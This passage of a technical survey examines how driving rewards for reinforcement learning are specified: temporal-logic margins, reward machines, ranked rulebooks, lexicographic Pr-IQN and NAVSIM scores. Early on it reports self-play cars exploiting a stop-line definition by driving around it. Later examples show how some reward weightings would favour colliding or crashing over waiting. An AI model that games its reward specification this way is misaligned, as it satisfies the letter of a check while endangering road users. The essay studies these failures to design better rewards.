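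Someone still has to write the code that decides when each proposition is true. "Stopped" might mean a speed below 0.1 metres per second within 2 metres of the line. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, object that most research treats this code as a black box, which makes errors more likely and the formulas harder to interpret. The self-play cars in Tartu learned to exploit such an error by driving around a stop line that covered only their own lane. If the machine used the same definition of "crossing", a car that drove around the line would leave it in the "approaching" state and never trigger a violation. Olivieri and colleagues let the designer write conditions such as "within this distance of that point" into the formula, and a general-purpose solver evaluates them. This makes the thresholds visible, but the designer still has to choose them.

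### A margin instead of a verdict

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities such as speed and distance. Besides a verdict of true or false, it gives a margin, which researchers call robustness. The margin is positive if the drive keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. A program computes it from the parts of the formula:

- For a comparison such as "speed at most 13", the margin is the distance from the threshold.
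- For "and", it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "or" the larger.
- For "not", it is the same margin with the opposite sign.
- For "always", it is the minimum over time, and for "eventually" the maximum.

Take the rule "always drive at most 13 metres per second and keep a gap of at least 5 metres", and a drive of three steps:

| Step | Speed (m/s) | Speed margin | Gap (m) | Gap margin | Smaller margin |
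|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

The margin of the whole drive is 0.5, the minimum of the last column, and it comes from the speed in step 3. A policy trained on this margin would increase its reward by slowing down slightly.

If the engineer measures speed in km/h instead, the limit becomes 46.8 and the speed margins become 7.2, 3.6 and 1.8. The smallest margin is now 1, from the gap, so the policy can raise its reward by keeping further back. Units therefore act as hidden weights, because they change which part of the rule the policy learns to improve without changing whether the drive keeps the rule.

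Dividing each margin by a typical value removes the units, but the engineer still has to choose those values, and the choice can change which margin is smallest and so determines the reward. If the engineer divides the speed margin by the 13 metres per second limit and the gap margin by the required 5 metres, the results are 0.04 and 0.2, and the speed margin is again the smaller. Dividing the gap margin by a sensor range of 50 metres instead reduces it to 0.02, which makes it smaller than the speed margin.

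### Machines and margins on a simulated motorway

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) combined the two approaches by using STL formulas to trigger the arrows of a reward machine. The margin of an "always" formula isn't final until the drive ends, so their program computes upper and lower bounds on it from the part driven so far. The machine follows an arrow once the relevant bound passes a threshold.

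One of the three tests used highway-env. The agent received its own position and speed and those of the four nearest vehicles ahead, and PPO trained it to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right lane. Short formulas, covering at most ten steps, triggered transitions between the machine's states. They described events such as being too close to a vehicle ahead, or staying out of the right lane, for ten steps. Longer formulas served only to test the trained agent. One required the car to stay in the right lane for 15 steps at some point in a 100-step drive.

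With a machine, the designer can make a reward depend on a condition, for instance by giving no reward for speed while the car is dangerously close to another car. An ordinary weighted sum adds the speed term regardless. But the designer still sets the reward on each arrow by hand, and if there are several machines, the program adds up their rewards using further weights. In the motorway test, performance improved during training with every set of values tried. Lowering the reward for staying out of the right lane made the car settle in that lane more often, which shows that the values steer the policy as intended. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues compared these settings only with each other, so the test doesn't show that the machine trains better drivers than a conventional reward does.

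The other two tests are more informative about learning. In a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key and then open a door, plain PPO did as well as PPO with the machine on a seven-by-seven grid. On a twelve-by-twelve grid, the average score over five runs was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it.

In the last test, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some agents reached A and stayed there, collecting about 800 points per episode when they could have earned about 3,000. The team added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 consecutive steps, counted from a start between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points. Successful policies never trigger this rule, so it doesn't penalise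 them. But the rule fixes a fault seen in one task, and its numbers fit only that task's layout and episode length, so designers can tune rules in logic to a single task too.

### Safety, then the lap, then comfort

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) generates the whole reward from a ranked list of requirements. Its main example is a racing car with seven requirements. The safety requirement, never hitting a wall, ranks highest. The target, completing a lap, comes second. The other five concern comfort and rank lowest: staying near the centre, keeping above a minimum speed, keeping below a maximum speed, steering gently and sending smooth commands.

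The base reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. To this they add potential-based shaping, in the form of the change in a potential Ψ at each step. Every requirement φ has a score $r(\varphi, s)$ between 0 and 1, and the potential weights each score by the scores of all the more important requirements:

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi}\Big(\prod_{\varphi'\ \text{above}\ \varphi} r(\varphi', s)\Big)\, r(\varphi, s)$$

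Suppose a car has not hit anything (safety score 1), has driven 60 per cent of the lap (0.6), and scores 1 and 0.5 on two comfort requirements. Then Ψ = 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the car hits the wall, the safety score and every other term fall to 0. The car loses all 2.5 points at once, so the formula implies a collision weight without anyone having to choose it.

The team used soft actor-critic to train policies for two driving tasks, lapping a track alone and following another car. They compared their reward with one that experts shaped by hand, two weighted sums of the same requirements, and two earlier methods that turn the whole task into a single formula and use its margin as the reward. The table gives the percentage of test drives that were safe and the percentage that were safe and also reached the target.

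| Reward | Alone: safe | Alone: safe and target | Following: safe | Following: safe and target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shaped by experts | 74 | 74 | 97 | 97 |
| Single formula, margin of whole drive | 38 | 32 | 94 | 12 |
| Single formula, margin of recent steps | 0 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 99 | 69 | 74 | 73 |
| Weighted sum, safety weighted most | 96 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| Hierarchical potential | 97 | 73 | 100 | 99 |

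The hierarchical reward clearly beat the weighted sums at following another car, but a weighted sum did just as well on the empty track. The single-formula rewards did badly on both driving tasks. The largest difference was in a test where a simulated robot walked on rough ground. The robot succeeded in 85 per cent of tests when trained with the hierarchical reward, 29 per cent with the experts' reward and 3 per cent with the weighted sums. Berducci and colleagues also ran their driving policies on real model racing cars, which lapped a track and followed a leader.

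The proof that the best policy stays the same assumes no discounting, but training used a discount factor of 0.99. The potential differences then no longer cancel, and the remainder includes a reward of about 1 per cent of the potential at every step. The formula as written also leaves a positive potential at the end of a completed lap and none after a crash, which acts as an extra crash penalty. Both effects probably help the car drive well, but because of them the proof doesn't apply to these training runs.

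Adding the comfort terms raised the share of time spent below the maximum speed from 36 to 99 per cent, and the share with smooth commands from 32 to 70 per cent. But the share spent above the minimum speed fell from 89 to 48 per cent. The hierarchy doesn't rank the comfort requirements against each other, so training determined this trade-off.

### When the reward comes too late

A formula that is only true or false gives the agent no reward until a drive satisfies it, so rewards are sparse again. At the stop line, the designer could add a small reward for going from the "approaching" state to the "stopped" state. But as with checkpoint bonuses, the car would keep that reward even if it then crossed in front of a lorry.

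Olivieri and colleagues instead combine two techniques to learn more from failed attempts. With counterfactual experience, the program also works out what a manoeuvre would have earned in each of the machine's other states. When a car rolls over the line without stopping, the program stores the violation, but it also stores the same crossing as if the machine had been in the "stopped" state, where it would have earned 1 point. With hindsight replay, the program changes the goal afterwards. If a car stops three metres past its parking bay, the program can treat the drive as a success for a bay three metres further on. On robot-control tasks with complex goals, the combination worked better than counterfactual experience alone. Both techniques reuse old experience, which PPO discards after each round, so they need a different learning algorithm.

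Another answer is to grade partial success. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives each proposition a value between 0 and 1 and updates the formula's value at every step, keeping a running maximum for "eventually" and a running minimum for "always". If the agent breaks a safety rule, such as by running a red light, it receives no positive reward for the rest of the episode.

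One experiment compared these graded monitors with true-or-false monitors on twelve standard tasks, none of them driving. It measured how much of the task the agents completed on average over the whole of training. The graded monitors did better in eleven tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. In swinging up a two-part pendulum, completion was 95 per cent with grading and 5 per cent without. But the hand-written rewards supplied with the tasks did better than the graded monitors in nine of the twelve. The monitors also need hand-set weights when a task has several formulas. For balancing a pole, the weights were 2 for reaching the goal position and 4 for staying balanced.

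### The worst moment hides the rest

Because "always" takes the minimum margin over the drive, improvements at any moment other than the worst one don't count. In the three-step drive above, the car could widen its last gap from 6 metres to 20 and the margin would still be 0.5. The effect is worse after a violation. If a car exceeds the speed limit by 3 metres per second near the start, its margin for the whole drive can't rise above −3, so it gains nothing by driving more slowly afterwards.

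One dominant requirement in a long formula can mask the others, even when the margins are properly scaled. Berducci and colleagues found that policies trained on a single formula tended either to rush unsafely towards the target or to drive so cautiously that they never arrived, and they attribute this to masking. Their method avoids the problem by scoring each requirement separately at every step.

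A policy can have a high average margin over many drives and still break the rule often. Suppose one policy has a margin of 10 on half its drives and −1 on the other half, while another always has a margin of 1. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but it breaks the rule on half its drives. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, train policies to maximise the probability of keeping the rule and use the average margin only to evaluate them.

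### Rules with deadlines

Many traffic rules also involve time. If the law required a three-second stop at the line, a reward machine for a simulator with ten steps per second would need about 30 extra states to count the steps. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines instead. The machine would set a clock to zero when the car stops, and the arrow into "done" would apply only if the clock showed at least three seconds. These machines can also penalize waiting in some states and not in others. The team tested them in two small grid worlds, including one where a taxi must collect its passenger before a deadline.

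A single clock isn't always enough. Suppose a car must slow down within three seconds of passing each warning sign. If it passes a second sign one second after the first, two deadlines run at once. Bozkurt and colleagues translate STL formulas into machines that keep a list of such deadlines, each with its own clock. The list becomes part of the agent's state, which makes the reward Markovian without storing the whole drive. A policy whose expected return is 1, the maximum, satisfies the rule with certainty.

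Tests of the method used PPO on five control tasks, from balancing a pole to moving a robotic hand. The agent had to reach a region on one side and then one on the other, without going too far in either direction. In a harder version, it also had to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison agents received the STL margin as their reward and had either a record of past measurements or a neural network that could build up its own memory. Without the deadline, policies trained with the new machines satisfied the rule essentially every time, and the comparison agents matched them in only one of the five tasks. With the deadline, the comparison agents did much worse, while the machines still produced optimal or nearly optimal policies.

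The two groups differed in both reward and memory, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A version of the machine with true-or-false conditions followed the rules about as often as the graded version, but usually with smaller margins. The main practical limit is the capacity of the list, which was 50 entries here. When the list is full, the program drops any new deadline and treats it as missed.

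### Rules that finite data can't settle

Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine with discounting can correctly express the temporal rule "eventually reach the goal" in every environment. Suppose a car can choose between two roads. On the first, it has a 0.9 probability of arriving after one step and otherwise never arrives. The second is jammed, and the car has only a 0.001 probability of getting through at each step, but it is certain to arrive eventually, so this road is better under the rule. With a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount factor of 0.99, however, the first road has the higher value, at 0.9 compared with about 0.09 for the second.

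Raising the discount factor to 0.99999 corrects the order, since the second road is then worth 0.99. But if the jam moves a thousand times more slowly, its value falls to about 0.09. The designer doesn't know these probabilities before training, so they can't be certain that any discount factor is high enough. The proof covers any reward machine, and even rewards based on the full history. Maximising the average reward per step avoids the problem for "eventually reach" and "always avoid". It doesn't avoid it for rules such as "return to the taxi rank again and again", for which no single machine defined on the propositions alone works in every environment.

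A second result concerns how much data an algorithm needs. For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms come with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. This limits how many clearly inferior policies the algorithm may produce during learning, and the limit can be calculated in advance from the number of states and actions and the accuracy required. Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm can offer this guarantee for "always avoid" or "eventually reach" rules. They report that Yang, Littman and Carbin, in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), proved the same for every LTL rule that can't be judged satisfied or violated within a fixed number of steps.

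Rare events can make a rule like "never crash" hard to learn from experience. Suppose one circuit is safe and another has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash per lap. A car that drives forever on the second circuit will certainly crash, so the rule gives the first circuit a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. Yet after 10,000 laps of the second circuit, there is a 99 per cent chance that the car hasn't crashed. No fixed number of laps is enough for an algorithm to reliably tell a safe circuit from a dangerous one, because the chance of a crash per lap could always be smaller.

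These proofs apply to drives that never end. They don't rule out a guarantee for an ordinary training episode, because a rule such as "no crash within 300 seconds" is settled after 3,000 steps at ten steps per second. They also don't rule out guarantees in restricted settings. For example, *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) covers environments without regions where an agent could circulate forever. A road network has many such regions, unless a time limit ends the drive.

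### Specifications that are too coarse to learn from

A specification can be correct and still give too little guidance. Suppose a car has to reach a junction and then a parking bay, and the area marked as the junction includes a one-way slip road that leads away from the bay. A car that enters the slip road has reached the junction but can no longer reach the bay, and the specification includes no instruction to avoid that part of the junction.

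Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present a program called AutoSpec that looks for such problems. It divides the task into stages, each of which requires the agent to reach one region while avoiding others. If the agent succeeds too rarely at a stage, the program examines sample drives and tries four repairs in turn:

- shrinking the target region to the part the agent can reach, and excluding places where it has failed
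- adding a waypoint halfway
- restricting the starting region to places from which the agent has succeeded
- looking for another route through the existing stages

Every repair AutoSpec makes leaves the specification stricter, so a drive that satisfies the new version also satisfies the original. Adjusting a reward weight doesn't guarantee that earlier requirements still hold. For example, an engineer who raises the time penalty to correct one fault can make a shortcut across the grass earn a higher reward than staying on the road.

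In a simulated building with 100 rooms, the repairs raised the probability of completing a five-stage task from almost zero to about 60 per cent. In further tests with randomly arranged walls and goals, the probability was about 60 per cent with AutoSpec and 20 per cent without it, and average training time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. The repairs depend on examples of success, however. With a different learning algorithm, which spread its attempts across all the stages at once, the agent never completed some stages, so AutoSpec had no successful examples to use for them.

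The repairs also depend on the map the program used to make them. A region drawn around successful drives in one town may exclude the only route through another, though an engineer who moves the car there can return to the original rule.

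## Can driving rules be ranked instead of weighed?

Traffic rules can conflict, and a driver has to break one to keep another. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a scooter rider who fell onto the road in front of a Waymo self-driving car. The car swerved out of its lane to avoid a collision. A weighted sum settles such conflicts by assigning each violation a number of penalty points. The alternative is to state which rule matters more, without saying how much more.

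### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed this approach in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, where they worked. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that takes a complete drive, including the movements of everyone else on the road, and returns a number. Zero means the drive follows the rule, and larger numbers mean worse violations. An STL margin with its sign reversed could serve as this number.

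The size of a violation matters because a car may be unable to avoid breaking a rule. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above it instead of recording only whether the car broke it. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes.

A drive $x$ is at least as good as a drive $y$ if every rule that $x$ breaks more badly than $y$ is outranked by some rule that $x$ breaks less badly. Suppose a cyclist falls 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 metres per second. A solid line separates the car from an empty oncoming lane. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it will still be moving at 4 metres per second when it reaches the cyclist. It could also swerve across the line:

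| Manoeuvre | Impact speed (m/s) | Time over the line (s) | Peak acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brake in lane | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Sharp swerve | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Gentle swerve | 0 | 4 | 3 |

If collisions rank first, the solid line second and comfort third, both swerves beat braking because neither hits the cyclist. The sharp swerve beats the gentle one because it spends less time over the line. Comfort would matter only if the two swerves tied on both collisions and the solid line.

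The order can also be partial. If the designer leaves the line and comfort unranked against each other, neither swerve is better than the other, but both still rank above braking. Censi and colleagues consider this useful because regulators could fix the priorities that concern safety and liability after a public debate, and manufacturers could decide the rest. Ranking two unranked rules, or adding a new rule below all the others, never reverses a preference that the rulebook already contains, whereas adding a term to a weighted sum can.

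Some weights remain even when rules are ranked. If two rules have equal priority, the designer can merge them into a weighted sum. In one of nuTonomy's tests, the weight within such a pair affected the car's path as it changed lanes near a junction.

### The order decides more than it seems to

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) tested a ranking of six rules in a motion planner, which searches for a good path instead of learning a policy. Avoiding collisions came first, followed by not crossing a solid line, not crossing a dashed line, pointing along the lane, driving at 2 metres per second or more, and driving at 15 metres per second or less. When a stationary vehicle blocked the lane and the car was going too fast to stop, the planner crossed the dashed line if the next lane had a gap. If not, it crossed the solid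 line onto the shoulder. When the car was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped.

But the rule to keep moving ranks below both lines, so a car that followed this order strictly would wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry, even if the next lane were empty.

Ranking one rule above another can also have disturbing consequences that the designers intend. Censi and colleagues simulated two vehicles appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards a car that could not stop in time. With a single collision rule, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which avoided fault but made the impact faster.

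### What a ranking demands of a weighted sum

Suppose a designer wants a weighted sum to rank safety above comfort. Comfort can add up to 100 points per episode, and the smallest safety difference that matters is 0.01. The safety weight $w$ then has to satisfy

$$0.01\,w > 100, \qquad \text{so } w > 10{,}000$$

If safety is the probability of finishing without a crash, a difference of 0.01 means one more crash per 100 drives. For one more crash per million drives to outweigh any gain in comfort, the weight on safety would have to exceed 100 million. The audit by Knox and colleagues led to a crash penalty of the same size.

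Smaller weights are enough if each rule counts only as kept or broken. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules with lower priority. Four strictly ranked rules get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A drive that breaks only the top rule has an error value of 8, while a drive that breaks all the others has 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so breaking the top rule always counts as more serious. The ranking can fail if the weights multiply the size of each violation. If the designer measures violations in seconds, breaking the top rule for half a second adds 4, which is less than the 7 added by breaking each of the others for one second.

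Veer and colleagues use similar weights, powers of a number slightly above 2, and add the average margin of all the rules to distinguish between drives that break the same rules. They prove that the resulting reward always matches the ranking of kept and broken rules. But if a crash is unavoidable, keeping to the maximum speed in the lowest rule earns more than any reduction in the crash's severity. With six rules and their base of 2.01, keeping the lowest rule adds 2.01 points, while the collision margin can change the total by at most 0.34.

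Weights that double with each rank also fail when an agent maximises an average over many drives, as in reinforcement learning. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, breaking the top rule by colliding on an extra 10 per cent of drives adds only 0.8 to the average error, while always keeping the lowest rule instead of always breaking it subtracts 1. Training on this error would therefore favour a policy that collides more often in order to keep the lowest rule. Chang and colleagues use the error values only to search for situations in which a finished driving agent fails.

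### Why no fixed weight is enough

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this limitation is general. When an agent has several rewards and a rule for combining them, a single reward computed from the current state and action can put all policies in the same order as the rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Strict priority is not equivalent to one, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that always agree or always conflict.

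A weighted sum cannot always reproduce a strict priority of safety over comfort, because policies can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts. A policy might take a risky gap on one drive in a thousand, or one in a billion. However large the safety weight, a fixed gain in comfort can outweigh a small enough loss in safety, which strict priority never allows.

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. If the designer already knows the desired policy, and it always takes the same action in the same state, some single reward makes it the best one. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does produce. They prove a similar result for maximising one reward while keeping another within a required limit.

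In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) start from the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these axioms, continuity, rules out strict priority. Without it, a reward becomes a list of numbers compared in order, where a later number matters only if all the earlier ones are tied. They identify when preferences need at least two numbers, and show that the best policies under these rewards keep many useful properties that constrained reinforcement learning loses.

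### Rulebooks inside a sum

Despite these limits, the first driving agents trained with rulebooks still received a single summed reward. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied an exception in German traffic law that lets a driver cross a solid line if something blocks the lane. Their reward penalises collisions, leaving the lane and leaving the road. Normally all three penalties have a coefficient of 1. Near an obstacle, the coefficients for the lane and the road drop to 0.1, so the car loses a tenth as many points for crossing the line or leaving the road.

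Bogdoll's team built 1,000 CARLA scenes, each with an 80-metre route and an obstacle in the lane. Agents that directly controlled steering and acceleration failed, and adding the rulebook made no clear difference. Results improved most when the agent chose short trajectories instead, and adding the rulebook then improved them further. Most remaining failures came from returning to the lane too early. The reward function used information from the simulator to determine when an obstacle was near, and the team chose the other reward values through a small set of experiments.

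Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, derived weights from a hierarchy. They scaled the terms to a common range and multiplied the weight by 0.25 at each lower level. Progress and collision risk each have a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. Risk at its maximum therefore outweighs style and comfort together, but a small increase in risk does not. Rulebooks often rank progress last, but the researchers ranked it equal to risk because an agent with little reward for progress might learn to stay parked.

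In dense traffic at junctions without signals, adding the risk term cut collisions from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent of drives, though the share of drives that left the road rose from zero to 12.8 per cent. This comparison tests the risk term, not the hierarchy, because no agent used the same terms with different weights.

The reward can also still favour hitting an obstacle over a long wait. The researchers tried to prevent this by not penalising agents for running out of time. But their style term includes a desired speed, and a stationary car loses 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 points per step for missing it. A crash at almost zero speed loses 25 points, so without discounting, waiting for more than 200 steps is worse than rolling into the obstacle.

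### Keeping the objectives separate

Many of the same researchers then stopped adding the terms together. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in another paper also titled *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, introduced Pr-IQN, which ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. It extends implicit quantile networks (IQN), an algorithm that estimates the whole range of returns an action might lead to, not just the average. In Pr-IQN, one network processes the camera and lidar data, and five output branches, called value heads, each estimate the returns for one objective.

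Pr-IQN treats two actions as equal on an objective unless their estimates differ by more than a tolerance. Without the tolerance, if standing still gave the car one millimetre more clearance than driving, the car would stand still to reduce risk, and progress would never be considered. The estimates are also noisy, so random error would often decide the ranking.

To measure that difference, it compares the actions at several quantiles. The 10 per cent quantile, for instance, is the return that the worst tenth of outcomes fall below. Suppose the car can brake or continue, and these are its rescaled safety estimates:

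| | Low quantile | Middle quantile | High quantile | Average shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brake | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Continue | −1.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Best at each quantile | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |

Continuing is slightly better than braking in most cases but much worse when things go badly. Braking's average shortfall from the best value at each quantile is 0.3 smaller than continuing's. With a tolerance of 0.2, the program discards continuing. With a tolerance of 0.4, it treats the two as equal and compares them on risk.

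The program works down the hierarchy in this way, and a lower objective can't restore an action that a higher one has ruled out. At least one action always survives. If several remain after the comfort objective, the car picks one at random. The order also affects training, because each value head estimates future returns using only the actions that have survived up to its own level. This keeps gains from dangerous actions out of the progress head's estimates.

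### Results at CARLA junctions

Abouelazm and colleagues tested Pr-IQN at three unfamiliar junctions without signals. They trained each version with three random seeds and evaluated each policy three times. Dense traffic had the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles, and light traffic had half as many.

| Method | Success, light traffic | Success, dense traffic | Collisions, dense traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
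| IQN, weighted sum | 0.737 | 0.434 | 0.538 |
| Ensemble of IQN heads, weighted sum | 0.704 | 0.498 | 0.485 |
| Separate heads, averaged | 0.594 | 0.391 | 0.604 |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.2 | 0.816 | 0.637 | 0.353 |
| Same, order not used in training | 0.816 | 0.612 | 0.335 |
| Same, risk and lane keeping unranked | 0.797 | 0.642 | 0.343 |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.4 | 0.763 | 0.455 | 0.512 |
| Same, comparing only the worst returns | 0.518 | 0.224 | 0.738 |

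Pr-IQN with a tolerance of 0.2 clearly beat the weighted sums, and its results varied less between runs. In dense traffic, the standard deviation of its success rate was 0.043, compared with 0.177 for IQN. Separate heads alone don't explain the gain, because averaging them gave worse results than a weighted sum. The larger network doesn't explain it either, since the ensemble had as many heads. But about 35 per cent of Pr-IQN's drives in dense traffic ended in a collision, which is far too many for a real car.

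Using the order in training raised the success rate in dense traffic slightly, from 0.612 to 0.637, but collisions rose too. Part of the higher success rate came from the car leaving the road less often. These differences are small for an experiment with only three seeds. Leaving risk and lane keeping unranked during training made little difference, so the designers could have left undecided which mattered more.

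### A tolerance is another number to tune

The tolerance mattered much more. At 0.4, Pr-IQN's success rate in dense traffic was 0.455, barely above IQN's 0.434 and below the ensemble's 0.498. Almost all of the advantage therefore depended on a hand-set number. The researchers report only two values, which they compared at the same junctions used for the main results. A new town could need a different tolerance, just as a new hairpin on the invented route needed a different road penalty.

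Theory gives little help in choosing the tolerance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that provably converges to a policy with strict priorities, provided the tolerance ends up above zero but below the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. A designer doesn't know those differences before training, and in driving they can be tiny. Larger tolerances have other faults. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents can fail to reach their goal whether the tolerance is a fixed amount or a share of the best value.

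A tolerance is still easier to interpret than a weight in one respect, because it sets how large a difference in safety must be to override progress. Choosing weights requires the same judgement, plus an estimate of how much every other term can add to the sum.

### Whose order?

Engineers also have to decide how to rank the rules. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They considered every priority below human safety open to discussion.

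Context changes the order too. An ambulance on duty may drive against the traffic, so progress can outrank keeping to the correct side of the road. A car with weak brakes should give distance higher priority. Nineteen individual rules have more than $10^{35}$ possible orders, so Chang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups. An engineer can then adapt the order by moving a whole group up or down.

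In the Reasonable Crowd dataset, people chose between pairs of drives in 92 scenarios. The default order matched the majority preference in 80.9 per cent of pairs, and a random forest, a statistical model trained on such choices, matched it in 82.3 per cent. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, since a typical annotator agreed with the overall preference only about 84 per cent of the time. The comparison left out progress and comfort, so it doesn't show whether people accept the order when safety conflicts with progress.

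The wording of a rule also changed the results. The default rule for keeping to the correct side of the road checks the car's whole outline. When the researchers checked only the car's centre, the preferred drive changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points.

Chang and colleagues also wrote a program that fits the order of the rule groups to people's choices. It tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that raises agreement most, and repeats until no swap helps. With safety-critical rules fixed at the top and a separate order for each scenario, agreement rose to 86 per cent after two rounds. Trying every possible order gave the same figure. But the program selected and scored each order on the same choices, so the orders may overfit to them.

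In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order favoured changing lanes to gain clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The program then ranked predictable driving above clearance for that scenario. As a more general repair, the researchers suggest distinguishing violations the car causes from those caused by others. A clearance rule written that way could keep its place in the order and would still apply when the car drives too close to someone.

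## What happens when a written driving score becomes the reward?

Benchmark designers also have to decide which faults matter most, and their scores often combine a ranking with weights. In NAVSIM, the benchmark on which Girgis and colleagues compared limits with hand-set weights, a planner receives camera images of a recorded scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller steers a simple model of the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. A program then computes the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

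$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

Each part lies between 0 and 1:

- **NC**, no at-fault collision, is 0 for a collision that is the car's fault, or 0.5 if the car hit a static object.
- **DAC**, drivable-area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- **EP**, ego progress, compares the distance covered along the route with what a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, considers safely achievable.
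- **TTC** is a time-to-collision check.
- **C**, comfort, is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

A plan that makes 80 per cent of the reference progress and passes every other check scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. The same plan scores 0.75 if it fails the comfort check and 0 if it leaves the road. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the planner PDM-Closed used this function to choose among its own proposals before the function became a benchmark score.

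*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced an extended version, EPDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

The new multipliers cover driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). Lane keeping (LK) fails if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for two seconds outside junctions. History comfort (HC) includes the car's recorded motion just before the plan, and extended comfort (EC) checks that successive plans agree. The program ignores a violation if the human driver in the same scene also committed it. In the full test, the planner must also plan from synthetic views of other positions. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that positions near where the first plan ends count most, and that the program multiplies the score from this second stage by the score from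 the first.

### Why researchers train on the score

Most planners on NAVSIM start by imitating recorded drivers. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out a mismatch between this training and the test, since a path close to the human's can still leave the road, while a very different path may be good. NAVSIM's score avoids this problem, and a program can compute it for any proposed path. Training on the score also satisfies CaRL's principle that the best drive under the reward should be the best under the metric, because the reward and the metric are then the same.

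Planners now match human drivers on PDMS. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.949 for TOAD, a planner that searches for the path with the highest predicted score, and 0.946 for the recorded human drivers.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, dropped imitation altogether. Their planner, ZTRS, chooses from 16,384 fixed paths, and the training program computes EPDMS for every one of them in every scene. They also tested which parts of the score the reward needs:

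| Parts in the reward | EPDMS | No at-fault collision | Progress | Extended comfort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety | 0.720 | 98.6% | 63.3% | 24.5% |
| Safety and progress | 0.824 | 98.4% | 83.8% | 49.8% |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 0.853 | 97.8% | 84.1% | 77.2% |

The overall gain is unsurprising, since each part added to the reward also counts in the test. The planner became slightly worse at avoiding collisions as its score rose.

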